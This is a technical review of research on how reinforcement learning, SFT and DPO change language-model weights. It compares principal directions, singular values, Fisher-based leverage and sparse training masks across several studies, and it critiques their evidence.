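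Some choices of weights may still be better than others. Zhu and colleagues got worse results when they trained only the weights most closely tied to a matrix's principal directions. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) found that masks chosen by Fisher information clearly beat random masks of equal size on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. This conflicts with the random-mask result from Adewuyi and colleagues, but the difference may be due to tuning. Adewuyi and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at each level of sparsity. A random mask trained at the same learning rate as a better-placed one would change the model's outputs less with each step.

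## RL updates and the strongest directions of the pretrained weights

Zhu and colleagues give the most developed explanation of why RL changes some weights more than others. They argue that RL avoids the principal directions of each pretrained matrix (the input and output directions with the largest singular values), while SFT changes them directly. Their Three-Gate Theory combines a limit on how far one RL step can move the outputs (the KL anchor), the pretrained weights' effect on where that step goes (model geometry), and bf16 rounding, which hides small changes (precision). They prove the limit under certain assumptions and prove that small updates rotate a matrix only slightly, but they do not prove that RL avoids the principal directions.

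### The limit on a single step

RL makes some of the model's own answers more likely and others less likely, so it aims at a target close to the current model. The ideal target is the one in the derivation of DPO, with the current model as the reference. Zhu and colleagues model an RL step as fitting the weights to this target and prove that, for small steps,

KL(new model ‖ current model) ≤ (1 + o(1)) · KL(target ‖ current model)

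where o(1) is a term that vanishes as the target approaches the current model. Roughly, a step cannot move the outputs further than the distance to the target.

The proof assumes smooth log-probabilities and a step that lands on the best-fitting weights nearby, whereas a real RL step follows one noisy gradient. A similar bound for algorithms with no drift penalty, such as DAPO, assumes that clipping keeps every probability ratio inside its band. But clipping only removes the incentive to push a ratio further out, so ratios can leave the band. The bound also applies to one step at a time, and steps add up. In a DAPO run without a penalty, the KL from the starting model rose steadily. An SFT step with a small learning rate also changes the outputs only slightly. Any real difference between RL and SFT here is in the target, because SFT examples can be far from anything the model would write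 and can keep pulling it the same way for many steps.

A limit on the outputs becomes a limit on the weights through the approximation KL ≈ ½·ΔᵀFΔ. If one step has a KL of at most K, and the Fisher information is at least μ in every direction the update can take, then for small K

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

up to a factor close to 1. Everything depends on μ. With K = 0.0001 nats, the bound is 0.014 if μ is 1 but 14 if μ is one millionth. For changes that leave the model's function alone, such as doubling a value matrix and halving the output matrix, the Fisher information is zero and there is no bound at all. Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a positive μ on the directions that training uses. They regard direct measurement of these sensitivities as too expensive, so the bound comes without a number for any real model.

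### Why a small update need not avoid the principal directions

The same reasoning for a single matrix gives ‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2δ/μ), where δ is the KL budget for that matrix and μ is now its own smallest Fisher information. Putting this limit into Wedin's theorem bounds the rotation of the top k directions:

sin(largest angle) ≤ √(2δ/μ) / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

Related theorems show that no singular value changes by more than the strength of the update, and that the squared changes sum to at most ‖ΔW‖². These are standard results about matrices, so they hold for any update of a given size, whether it comes from RL, SFT or random noise.

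None of these bounds addresses whether an update avoids the principal directions. For example, adding 0.1 to the 3 in diag(3, 1) changes the matrix only along its strongest direction, yet this update satisfies every bound and doesn't rotate the singular vectors at all. A small measured rotation is therefore not evidence that an update avoided the principal directions.

To get from small to off-principal, Zhu and colleagues argue that a fixed KL budget allows longer moves where the Fisher information is low, so constrained training should end up there. I.e., they treat the budget as if it also chose the direction. The gradient chooses the direction, and it tends to point the other way. Both F and the policy gradient ∇J are averages over the same vectors g, the gradients of the log-probability. For any unit direction u, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

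(uᵀ∇J)² ≤ E[Â²] · uᵀFu

so a direction with little Fisher information also receives little gradient. Plain gradient descent has no built-in preference for insensitive directions. AdamW might create one, since it enlarges steps where gradients are small, but the theory does not model AdamW. It also needs the principal directions to be the sensitive ones, which is a separate empirical question.

### Singular values and rotation after training

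The measurements are more persuasive than the theory, though they have a problem with size. Zhu and colleagues compared matrices before and after training on two main model pairs. On Qwen3-8B, one group had run SFT and then RL in sequence. The other pair was the separate SFT and RL runs on Qwen3-14B-Base. For each matrix they computed the principal angles and the spectral drift,

‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖

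where σ(W) is the list of singular values in order, W₀ the starting matrix and W₊ the trained one. RL left the singular values almost identical and barely rotated the top directions, while SFT changed both much more.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on their own Qwen3-8B runs in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*. In a representative layer, SFT rotated the top directions by more than 10 degrees and RLVR by less than 0.5 degrees. Spectral drift was about 10⁻³ for SFT and 10⁻⁵ for RLVR. On-policy distillation, in which a stronger model grades every token of the student's own answers, fell in between, with a rotation of about 1 degree and a spectral drift of about 10⁻⁴.

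Zhu and colleagues found the same small rotations in models trained with RL as agents for web research, software engineering and online shopping, and in two Llama models trained on preferences with DPO and the related method SimPO. The theory does not quite cover the preference-trained models, because DPO and SimPO generate no new answers during training and so lack the on-policy step that the KL bound describes.

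Spectral drift can never exceed relative displacement, since the change in the singular values is at most ‖ΔW‖ and ‖σ(W₀)‖ equals ‖W₀‖. A small update therefore has small drift. The SFT updates in these comparisons are far larger than the RL updates. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) measured 29 training stages in public models, including the Qwen3-8B pipeline that Zhu and colleagues use. That pipeline's SFT stage had a relative displacement of 0.29, the largest of any SFT stage they measured. When RL followed SFT, the RL update was between 0.4% and 17% of the size of the two combined. A fair test would scale the SFT and RL updates to the same norm before comparing rotations, which these measurements don't do.

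Several groups dispute that SFT distorts the singular values. Qi and colleagues found a cosine of at least 0.9999 between the singular values before and after every stage, including SFT. Cosine is unaffected by uniform rescaling and mostly reflects the largest values. Their stricter measure does show a difference between stages. The most-changed singular value moved by less than 0.04% of the largest one in RL or DPO stages after SFT, by less than 0.3% in light SFT runs, and by 8.6% in the Qwen3-8B SFT stage. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports negligible changes to the singular values of the query, key and value matrices under both SFT and RL. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that SFT and RL also rotate the singular vectors in almost the same way, which contradicts Zhu and colleagues.

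The Qwen3-14B pair comes closest to a controlled comparison, but the two analyses of it disagree. Qi and colleagues find the SFT and RL updates nearly identical in direction and size, and conclude that one can infer little about an update's geometry from the name of the algorithm. But they list the starting model as Qwen3-14B, which had already been through post-training, while Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base. If Zhu and colleagues are right, subtracting the wrong model would add the same large difference to both updates and make them look alike. Qi and colleagues probably did subtract the wrong model, rather than only mislabel it, because RL left far more of the weights unchanged than SFT did, which would be strange if the two updates were nearly identical.

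Most of the benefit of training does not depend on changes to the singular values. Qi and colleagues write each update in the singular directions of the pretrained matrix and delete the diagonal, the part that changes the singular values to first order. Of 25 training stages that had improved the model by at least a point, 24 stayed within 4.3 points of the score with the full update on mathematics tests. The exception, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers, lost 20.3 points and fell into long loops of second-guessing itself. In most of the other stages, the diagonal held about 1% of the update's squared norm or less, so deleting it removed very little. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) describes a similar test, in which restoring the original singular values of 108 fine-tuned models changed task accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

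### Changes to principal weights

Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each pretrained matrix from only its top k singular components and called the entries with the largest absolute values the principal weights. If 30% of a matrix's weights were principal and RL changed weights at random, about 30% of the changed weights would be principal. The actual share was below chance across layers, while the share that fell on the smallest weights was well above chance.

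In Shen and colleagues' RLVR run, 27.8% of the weights changed, and 73.5% of those were among the smallest 30%. This means that about 68% of the small weights changed, compared with only about 11% of the rest. Under SFT, 92.7% of the weights changed, and 31.9% of those were among the smallest 30%, which is close to chance. But when 92.7% of the weights change, the share of them in any fixed 30% of the matrix must be between 24.5% and 32.4%, so this measure can't show that SFT targets principal weights.

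Rounding could explain the low overlap between RL's changes and the principal weights. An entry that is large in the reconstruction is usually large in the matrix itself, and a large bf16 weight needs a larger change before its stored value moves. Zhu and colleagues found that many of the principal weights that did change were small. When they excluded small weights from the principal set, the overlap dropped further. They take this as stronger evidence that RL updates avoid the principal weights, but rounding would also produce this drop. Comparing principal weights with other weights of the same size would separate the two explanations.

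Principal weights also differ from principal directions. For example, in a matrix with rows (10, 1) and (10, 1), the principal weights are the two 10s, and the only output direction with a nonzero singular value is (1, 1). An update that adds 0.1 to each of the 1s changes no principal weight, but its output is always a multiple of (1, 1).

### How much of an update lies along the principal directions

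*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the update more directly, along the singular directions themselves. In a full-parameter RLVR run on a 1.5-billion-weight model, the update was spread evenly from the strongest directions to the weakest, as would be expected if it favoured no direction. Nearly all of it lies outside the top few directions, but only because there are so many others.

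Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, measured individual training steps and corrected for chance. They split each step into a part that touches the top k input or output directions and a part that touches neither. For a random update to a matrix with m rows and n columns, the expected share that touches neither is

(m − k)(n − k) / (mn)

In their GRPO runs, the share averaged 93.8% for Qwen3-8B and 97.7% for GLM4-9B, which they interpret as agreeing with the off-principal finding. Whether the results do agree depends on k. If k is 8, the value their training method uses, a random update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would have a share of 99.6%, and the Qwen3 updates would overlap the principal directions about 16 times as much as random ones. The 93.8% would match chance only if k were about 130.

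I think RL updates lie mostly outside the principal directions of the pretrained weights only in the sense that almost any update does. The evidence that they avoid those directions more than a random update of the same size would is much weaker, and the step-by-step figures may even be evidence of the opposite.

### Rotating a layer without changing its function

Zhu and colleagues tested the role of the pretrained weights with an experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base. Within an attention head, the value matrix Wᵥ feeds the output matrix Wₒ, so one can replace them with RWᵥ and WₒRᵀ, where R is a rotation. Since RᵀR is the identity, the rotations cancel and the layer computes the same function as before. Reordering the heads also preserves this function, as long as all four attention matrices follow the same new order. The researchers rotated and reordered layer 20, only rotated layer 25, and then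 ran RL as usual.

The overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in a normal run fell to chance level in the two altered layers but stayed high in all the others. The researchers call this strong causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model steers the updates.

A less interesting explanation for a collapse in overlap by position is that the rotation only changed the coordinates. Suppose that in the normal run the update adds 0.1 to one weight and leaves its neighbour in the same head alone, so the pair of changes is (0.1, 0). After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same functional change is (0.071, 0.071), which alters both weights. With plain SGD and the same sampled answers, the gradient of the rotated matrix is the rotated gradient, so the whole run would be the original run in new coordinates. Overlap by position would collapse even though the singular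 values, every principal angle and the geometry relative to the function stayed the same.

Reordering the heads is simpler still, because it moves each head's weights to new positions and their updates move with them. This holds even for AdamW, which is sensitive to rotations.

The experiment rules out some explanations, such as the training software favouring fixed rows regardless of what they contain. Its result also fits the shared bands of changed weights, which run along the attention-head coordinates that the rotation mixes. But it doesn't show whether the pretrained geometry steers the updates or the updates depend on the arbitrary basis in which the weights are stored. Undoing the rotation before comparing the updates would help to tell these apart. So would comparing how much of each update lies along the principal directions, because that doesn't depend on the basis.

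### Training only the principal weights

If RL has to avoid principal weights, training only those should work badly. Zhu and colleagues tried this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with masks they computed from the pretrained weights alone. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
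| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Principal weights do worst, but only by about 1.5 points below the other half of the matrix. The 74% mask beats a random mask of the same size by 1.5 points after 500 steps, but almost all of that advantage comes from the 30 problems of one competition, AIME 2024. On the other three tests, the two masks score within half a point of each other.

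The principal-only model's outputs also moved away from the starting model's more slowly than the other models' outputs did. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as blocked learning, but in their theory principal weights are the sensitive ones, so changing them should move the outputs faster. Rounding is a simpler possible explanation, because at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ most steps on large weights are too small to change the bf16 copy. Zhu and colleagues used that learning rate for every mask, whereas Adewuyi and colleagues had to retune it for theirs.

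### PiSSA and MiLoRA

LoRA gives another way to choose the directions. In its standard form, the low-rank addition BA starts with a random A and with B at zero. PiSSA, a variant designed for SFT, starts instead from the top r singular parts of the pretrained matrix:

B₀ = UᵣΣᵣ^½,  A₀ = Σᵣ^½Vᵣᵀ

Here Uᵣ and Vᵣ hold the top r output and input directions, and Σᵣ holds their singular values. PiSSA subtracts B₀A₀ from the frozen weights, so the model starts out unchanged but training acts on the strongest parts of its weights.

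Zhu and colleagues predicted that this would work poorly for RL. Across three ranks and three learning rates, PiSSA showed no clear gain over LoRA, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early. PiSSA failed more severely in a longer run by Yin and colleagues on the same 1.5-billion-weight model. The model averaged 40.5% on mathematics tests before training, 44.9% after full training, 42.5% after LoRA and 0.2% after PiSSA.

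MiLoRA is built like PiSSA but starts from the weakest singular components. According to the theory, it should be ideal for RL, but it also collapsed, to 18.0%. Yin and colleagues found that its final update had a sharp spike in the principal directions. They argue that the weakest singular values are so small that the adapter starts near zero, and the gradient then pulls it toward the principal directions. But standard LoRA also starts at zero and trains normally. A pull toward the principal directions would also be hard to reconcile with the claim that RL avoids them.

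Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, put much of the blame on the scaling by singular values. One plain gradient step from PiSSA's starting point changes the product BA by

−η( G·VᵣΣᵣVᵣᵀ + UᵣΣᵣUᵣᵀ·G )

where G is the gradient for the full matrix. A singular value of 20 makes the step along its direction 20 times as large. The model's outputs then move too far too quickly, and training becomes unstable. This accounts for PiSSA more easily than for MiLoRA, whose singular values are the smallest ones.

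They then removed the scaling and kept the directions. One adapter starts with A = Vᵣᵀ, the top input directions, and B = 0. A second uses the weakest input directions. Both trained stably and beat standard LoRA. Starting in the top input directions is evidently not harmful in itself, so PiSSA's collapse is weak evidence that RL must avoid those directions. Hanqing Zhu, the lead author of *The Path Not Taken*, also co-authored this later work.

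PiSSA is not reliably better for SFT either. *MiLoRA* (2024) reports average scores of 73.8 for PiSSA, 77.6 for LoRA and 79.2 for MiLoRA on eight question-answering and commonsense tests with LLaMA2-7B.

### Keeping updates out of the principal directions

RL might work better if its updates avoided the principal directions, even if ordinary RL doesn't avoid them. Yang and colleagues noticed that the updates overlapped with these directions in bursts, and that sustained or repeated bursts often preceded a fall in validation accuracy. To test whether the link was causal, they took the GRPO update at step 150 of a tool-use run on Qwen3-8B and rescaled its component along the principal directions, keeping the norm of each layer's update fixed. Accuracy fell steadily as this component grew and rose when they removed it. Adding a random component of the same size reduced accuracy much less. This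 experiment is the best evidence in this literature that the principal directions matter, because it held the size of the update constant.

Their method, GCPO (geometrically constrained policy optimization), builds the restriction into a LoRA-style update:

ΔW = s · P·L·R·Q

L and R are the trainable low-rank matrices, and s is a constant. P removes anything written to the top k output directions, and Q removes anything read from the top k input directions. With k = 8, P and Q together exclude only about 0.4% of the dimensions along which a matrix of width 4,096 can change. Larger values of k lowered accuracy.

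GCPO had the highest average score on all three tasks with both models, beating the best alternative by 1.0 to 2.4 points, and its accuracy varied less during training. The test sets contain only 50 mathematics problems, 17 programming problems and 68 tool-use requests, so a single programming problem accounts for almost 6 points. Plain GRPO, whose instability motivated the work, ran at ten times the learning rate of the other full-parameter methods, which may explain some of that instability.

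The comparison with unrestricted LoRA of the same rank is cleaner. On GLM4-9B, GCPO scored 74.6 in mathematics and LoRA 72.3, a gap of about one problem out of 50. Blocking only the input or only the output directions gave about 73.5. The untrained model scored 66.5. Training in a random subspace left that score unchanged, and training only in the principal subspace lowered it to 62.6. Training only in the strongest directions therefore looks harmful, but the benefit of keeping ordinary RL out of them is too small to be sure of with so few problems.

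## How much a given weight change alters the model's outputs

The argument that RL avoids the principal directions rests on the assumption that the outputs are most sensitive to changes in those directions. Shiromani measures sensitivity without using singular values. The measure, leverage, compares how far an update moves the outputs with how far a random change of the same size would move them. Released RL updates move the outputs hundreds of times as far as random changes of the same size, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Zhu and colleagues that RL settles into low-curvature directions.

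### Computing leverage

The predicted KL of an update Δ, ½·ΔᵀFΔ, comes from the variance of the change in the logits, so the calculation needs only the rate at which each logit changes as the weights move along Δ. One Jacobian–vector product supplies all of these rates. The program runs the model as usual, but alongside every intermediate value it carries that value's rate of change. For a linear layer h = Wx the rule is

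ḣ = ΔW·x + W·ẋ

where ẋ is the rate of change of the layer's input, passed on from earlier layers. After the last layer, the carried values are the rates for the logits. The pass costs about as much as three ordinary ones.

A simpler method is to add a small fraction of the update to the weights and measure the resulting KL divergence. This is unreliable for tiny updates because, in 32-bit arithmetic, the measured KL stops falling at about 3×10⁻⁸ nats. In one run, dividing that minimum by a very small squared distance overstated the sensitivity by a factor of up to 72. Where the simpler method was reliable, the two methods nearly always agreed to within 4%.

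Leverage then divides the update's sensitivity by that of random directions r from the same starting weights:

ρ = (ΔᵀFΔ / ‖Δ‖²) / (average of rᵀFr / ‖r‖²)

Leverage depends only on the direction of the update, because its size cancels out. Suppose a model has 100 weights and its outputs respond to changes along only one direction, where the Fisher information is 1. The average sensitivity over random directions is then 0.01, so an update exactly along the sensitive direction has a leverage of 100. An update with only 9% of its squared norm along that direction still has a leverage of 9, even though the other 91% has no effect on the outputs.

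The quadratic formula itself is accurate for small enough changes. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the same formula on changes to a model's internal activations instead of its weights. Across 99 measurements in 11 models, the actual KL was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the prediction, with a median ratio of 1.000.

### Keeping the sizes and randomising the signs

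An update could have high leverage because it changes sensitive weights, or because it changes many weights in a coordinated way. To separate these, Shiromani keeps the size of every weight's change and flips its sign at random. Written out, the quadratic form is

ΔᵀFΔ = Σᵢ FᵢᵢΔᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ FᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ

Random signs make the second sum average to zero, which leaves the diagonal part, the sum of the weights' separate effects.

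If two weights each have Fᵢᵢ = 1, with Fᵢⱼ = 0.9 between them, raising both by 1 gives 3.8. Raising one and lowering the other gives 0.2, because their effects on the outputs nearly cancel. The average over all sign choices is 2, so the first update has a leverage of 1.9 relative to its sign-flipped copies. With more weights, the leverage can be much larger even if each pair interacts weakly. For a million weights with Fᵢᵢ = 1 and Fᵢⱼ = 0.001, raising all of them equally gives a leverage of about 1,000.

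### Results for released models

Shiromani measured updates from the Olmo-3-7B, Tülu-3-8B and Zephyr-7B models on about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chats, mathematics and code. For most updates, Shiromani compared the update with random directions at the checkpoint where that stage of training began. The two stretches of pretraining were measured backwards from their final checkpoint. RL-Zero is RLVR applied directly to the pretrained model.

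| Stage | Updates | Relative displacement | Leverage | Leverage against sign-flipped copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, late stretches | 2 | 0.37–0.38 | 0.78–0.95 | 0.82–0.92 |
| SFT | 2 | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 | 3.0–3.5 |
| RL-Zero | 5 | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 | 354–1,226 |
| RLVR after DPO | 3 | 0.0007–0.0011 | 410–665 | 264–533 |
| DPO | 4 | 0.0004–0.0014 | 378–22,570 | 489–9,844 |

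RL updates keep most of their leverage when compared with sign-flipped copies, so most of it comes from coordination between weights. The signs of the changes fit together in a way that those of random changes almost never do. For each update, dividing one leverage column by the other gives the sensitivity of the changed weights taken one at a time. For the five RL-Zero updates, this is only 0.9 to 1.3 times the average weight's sensitivity, so RL's changes look nearly random when each weight is considered separately.

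Measures that use only the diagonal of F miss this high leverage. *MixSD* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning adds knowledge to a model, defines a "Fisher alignment ratio" that is similar to leverage but estimated from the diagonal alone. For the RL-Zero updates, such a ratio would probably be close to 1, whereas leverage computed with the full F is in the hundreds.

Leverage depends on the text used to measure it. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics had a leverage of 4,356 on short worked problems and 235 on Wikipedia text. Leverage also depends on the starting checkpoint, because the random baseline differs between checkpoints. In another model, Pythia-1.4B, Shiromani measured the update from one long stretch of pretraining and found that leverage was 3.5 to 5.6 times higher from the end of the stretch than from the start. Small differences between models in the table therefore mean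 little.

### Potent per unit, small in total

High leverage doesn't mean a large change in behaviour, because the predicted KL is proportional to leverage times squared displacement. The Olmo-3 SFT and RL-Zero models both start from the same pretrained weights, so they share a baseline and one can compare them directly. With typical values,

SFT: 5.5 × 0.15² = 0.124

RL: 700 × 0.001² = 0.0007

The RL update produces about 127 times as much predicted KL per unit of squared distance as the SFT update. But the SFT update moves the weights 150 times as far, which makes its squared distance 22,500 times as large and its predicted KL about 177 times as large.

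The RL half of this comparison is well supported. In 10 of the 12 RL and DPO updates that Shiromani tested, the quadratic formula held roughly all the way to the trained model. For the two Olmo-3 SFT updates, it held for only the first 3% to 10% of the distance, so the figure of 0.124 is an extrapolation. It is unlikely to be far too high, because in two other large updates, which moved a 1.5-billion-weight model by 12% and 16% of its norm, the actual KL was 1.2 to 2.1 times the quadratic prediction.

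Token-level measurements also point to a larger total shift under SFT. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared next-token distributions before and after training and found that SFT strongly changed many more of them than RLVR did.

It is also better to measure the total KL directly than to infer it from the weights. In *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025), KL on the new task predicted how much a model forgot with a score of 0.96, while the size of the update weighted by Fisher information scored 0.58. If that weighting used only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, as is common, it left out the coordination between weight changes that accounts for most of an RL update's effect.

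### Why distance accounts for much of the gap

The released SFT updates are far larger than the RL updates, and leverage falls as SFT proceeds, so Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with each method, using fp32 master weights, and measured leverage during training. At the lowest learning rate, SFT's leverage fell from 267 to 35 as displacement rose from 0.00024 to 0.0013. GRPO's leverage was about 280 to 300 at a similar early displacement, so the two methods barely differed at that point.

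Leverage fell roughly as a power of displacement in the SFT and DPO runs, with exponents from −0.7 to −1.7 for SFT and −0.3 to −1.2 for DPO. With an exponent of −1.3, doubling the displacement cuts leverage to 41% of its value, so the predicted KL rises by a factor of 1.6, compared with 4 if leverage were constant. GRPO leverage showed no such decline, staying between 200 and 320 at all three learning rates. These runs lasted only 150 steps, but leverage was also stable in the much longer run of the released OLMo-2-1B model, where it stayed between 480 and 620 at 13 checkpoints up to step 2,600.

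In models with 7 billion weights, the released RL-Zero and RLVR updates had 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of an SFT run at the same displacement. The gap in the table of released models is around a hundredfold, so most of that gap seems to come from how far each stage moved the weights. However, the 7-billion SFT run used a different base model, and there was only one run at each learning rate.

One possible reason for the flat leverage under GRPO is that its steps are nearly independent. If n steps δ are independent and average to zero, then

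average of ΔᵀFΔ = n × average of δᵀFδ

average of ‖Δ‖² = n × average of ‖δ‖²

and the ratio stays at its single-step value. This fits the earlier finding that successive RL gradients are almost unrelated. For leverage to fall, movement along the sensitive directions has to slow down or reverse while other movement continues. SFT may do this once the model fits the examples, but nobody has tested this explanation.

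Something similar does seem to happen in pretraining, where leverage falls all the way to 1. Shiromani explains this with a simple model of SGD near a minimum, in which the curvature of the loss equals F and the noise in each gradient has covariance F/B for batch size B. The spread Σ of the weights then settles where

FΣ + ΣF = (η/B)·F

The solution is Σ = (η/2B)·I, which means the weights spread equally in every direction. Noise pushes them harder along sensitive directions, but the loss also pulls them back harder, and the two effects cancel. Leverage on prose was still 4 to 15 over stretches of 814 pretraining steps, and fell to about 1 by 30,000 steps. On mathematics and code it was sometimes as high as 25 even over long stretches, which the theoretical model doesn't explain.

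### The recipe and the number format

Leverage varies so widely across DPO runs that it may not be a property of the algorithm. The released OLMo-2-1B DPO model has a displacement of 0.000852 and a leverage of 1,452. Shiromani's two reruns of that DPO stage had similar displacements, 0.000859 and 0.000855, and similar leverages, 1,447 and 1,504. A plain DPO recipe from the same starting point had a leverage of only 237 to 311 at about the same displacement.

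The difference came partly from the released recipe's loss, which divides each answer's log-probability by its length so that long answers don't dominate. Replacing it with the standard loss cut leverage by a factor of 5.5 to 7.3. Using different training data cut leverage by a factor of 1.8, and shortening the context length had almost no effect. With the released loss and data, at a displacement of 0.0004, leverage was about 2,200 with a batch size of 128 and 500 with a batch size of 8. But in smaller runs with the standard loss, the larger batch made no difference. A single released model is therefore poor evidence that DPO itself is more potent than RLVR.

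Training directly on bf16 weights, with no fp32 master copy, also distorts the measurement. It lowered leverage by a factor of 1.8 to 7.3 at the same displacement. For example, leverage in SFT at a displacement of 0.002 was about 7 instead of 32.

At the lowest learning rate, rounding allowed only weights smaller than about 0.00026 to change. Shiromani found that the changes then fell on weights 5 to 14 times as sensitive as the average in their matrices, an effect absent with fp32 master weights. The smallest weights in this model therefore appear to be more sensitive than the rest, per unit of change. Zhu and colleagues treat small weights as easy for RL to change because rounding hides fewer of their changes. That may well be true, but it doesn't mean that changing them has little effect on the model's outputs.

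### Why insensitive weights receive small gradients

Gradients give another view of the same question. In their work on Fisher information, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected gradient for a weight is at most a signal scale times the square root of that weight's Fisher information. Let hᵢ be the derivative of log π(y | x) with respect to weight i. Since the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, the average of hᵢ over the model's own answers is zero. Subtracting the mean reward r̄ for a prompt therefore leaves the policy gradient unchanged:

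gᵢ = E[r·hᵢ] = E[(r − r̄)·hᵢ]

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the gradient along a direction, applied to a single weight, then becomes

|gᵢ| ≤ √E[(r − r̄)²] · √E[hᵢ²] = (signal scale) · √Fᵢᵢ

For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is at most ¼, so the signal scale is at most ½.

The SFT gradient has the same form, with a different signal. If ν(y | x) is the probability of an answer in the training examples, the gradient is E[(ν/π − 1)·hᵢ], still averaged over the model's own answers. If the examples always give one answer, and the model assigns it a probability of one in a million, the signal scale is about 1,000. For long answers it can be many orders of magnitude larger. A weight with little Fisher information must have a small expected gradient in RL, but the bound allows a large one in SFT on answers the model gives low probability.

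Zhang and colleagues tested the link on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Before training, the 1% of weights with the most Fisher information included 47% of the 1% with the largest RL gradients, compared with 1% expected by chance. After 1,000 training steps, more than 70% of the weights that started in the top 1% by Fisher information were still there.

Zhang and colleagues also asked why most weights have so little Fisher information. At a single position, a weight's Fisher information is the variance of its effect on the logits, taken over the tokens the model might produce next. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" by similar amounts barely changes the choice between them. When they drew pairs of tokens using the model's own probabilities, the difference between a weight's effects on the two logits was 16% as large as for pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary,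 and it fell to 4% by the end of training.

They take this as evidence that likely tokens respond similarly to changes in most weights. But the model's confidence alone could produce much of the effect. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9, two draws will be the same token at least 81% of the time, which leaves no difference to measure. The experiment changes both how concentrated the probability is and which tokens receive it, so it cannot separate these explanations.

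### Training only the sensitive weights

If the useful gradient is concentrated in sensitive weights, training those alone should work. Zhang and colleagues estimated the Fisher information from 800 answers before training, chose the most sensitive weights across the whole model, and froze the rest for 1,000 RL steps. Averaged over four training seeds, accuracy on MATH-500 was 22.7% for the untrained model and 56.4% after training all the weights.

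| Share of weights trained | Most sensitive weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7 | 23.2 |
| 0.1% | 51.4 | 23.9 |
| 0.5% | 54.0 | 26.4 |
| 1% | 55.0 | 31.1 |
| 5% | 56.0 | 47.6 |

The most sensitive 0.1% of weights recovered 85% of the gain from full training, and the most sensitive 5% recovered 99%. Random masks of the same sizes recovered about 4% and 74%. In on-policy distillation, the most sensitive 1% recovered 99% of the gain.

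Adewuyi and colleagues found that training a random 1% of the weights was enough, but they used 100 times the learning rate of full training, which makes up for the frozen weights. Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate, 5×10⁻⁷, for every mask. A mask of sensitive weights has much more of the total gradient than a random mask, so its learning rate needs a smaller increase.

Rounding may have widened the gap further. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights in fp32 but ran the model in bf16. At that precision, a weight of 0.02 must move at least 120 steps of 5×10⁻⁷ in one direction before the model's outputs change. If sensitive weights also tend to be small, changes to them would affect the outputs sooner.

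Both results can therefore be right. To test whether it still matters which weights are trained after the learning rate is retuned, one would have to tune the rate separately for sensitive and random masks on the same model and task, and train both for the full 1,000 steps.

The masks also help explain why RL updates look neutral when weights are considered individually, even though RL gradients favour sensitive weights. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, which removes most of the difference in step size between sensitive and insensitive weights but largely keeps the signs. This would preserve the coordination between weights but erase their ranking. SGD does not rescale gradients, so the weights it changes should be much more sensitive than average. This prediction would be easy to check on existing models.

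### Flat or sensitive directions?

Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a stand-in for sensitive directions rather than measuring sensitivity directly. They cited experiments in which changing those weights badly damaged reasoning. Leverage measures output sensitivity directly, and the results contradict the claim that RL prefers flat directions.

Part of the disagreement could be about the word "curvature". The Fisher information describes how sharply the outputs respond, while the second derivatives of the RL loss describe how sharply the training objective bends. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) derives the latter for GRPO. With one update per batch of n answers, it is

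−(1/n) · Σᵢ Âᵢ·(gᵢgᵢᵀ + Hᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of answer i and Hᵢ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The Fisher information averages the same products gᵢgᵢᵀ without the advantages. Because advantages are positive for good answers and negative for bad ones, the terms can cancel in the loss but not in the Fisher information.

RL can move the weights in a direction where its objective has zero curvature but the model's outputs are as sensitive as possible. This happens in a model with one weight θ and two possible answers. Let the right answer have probability s(θ), where s is the logistic function, and a reward of 1, while the wrong answer has a reward of 0. The expected reward is then s(θ). At θ = 0, its slope is ¼ and its second derivative is zero, so the objective is locally linear. The Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the output distribution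 is to θ, is s·(1 − s) = ¼ at that point, the highest it can be in this model.

This does not support Zhu and colleagues' argument, because it limits KL, for which the relevant curvature is the Fisher information. The RL loss is also not always flat along the directions in which training has moved the weights. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) measured the curvature of a GRPO loss for mathematics along a direction that returns a chosen 9.8% of the model's units to their earlier values. The curvature was 4.5 to 7.4 times as large as along matched random directions. But the researchers chose that direction because it was useful for repairing the model, and the curvature changed sign during training, so the result may not represent RL updates in general.

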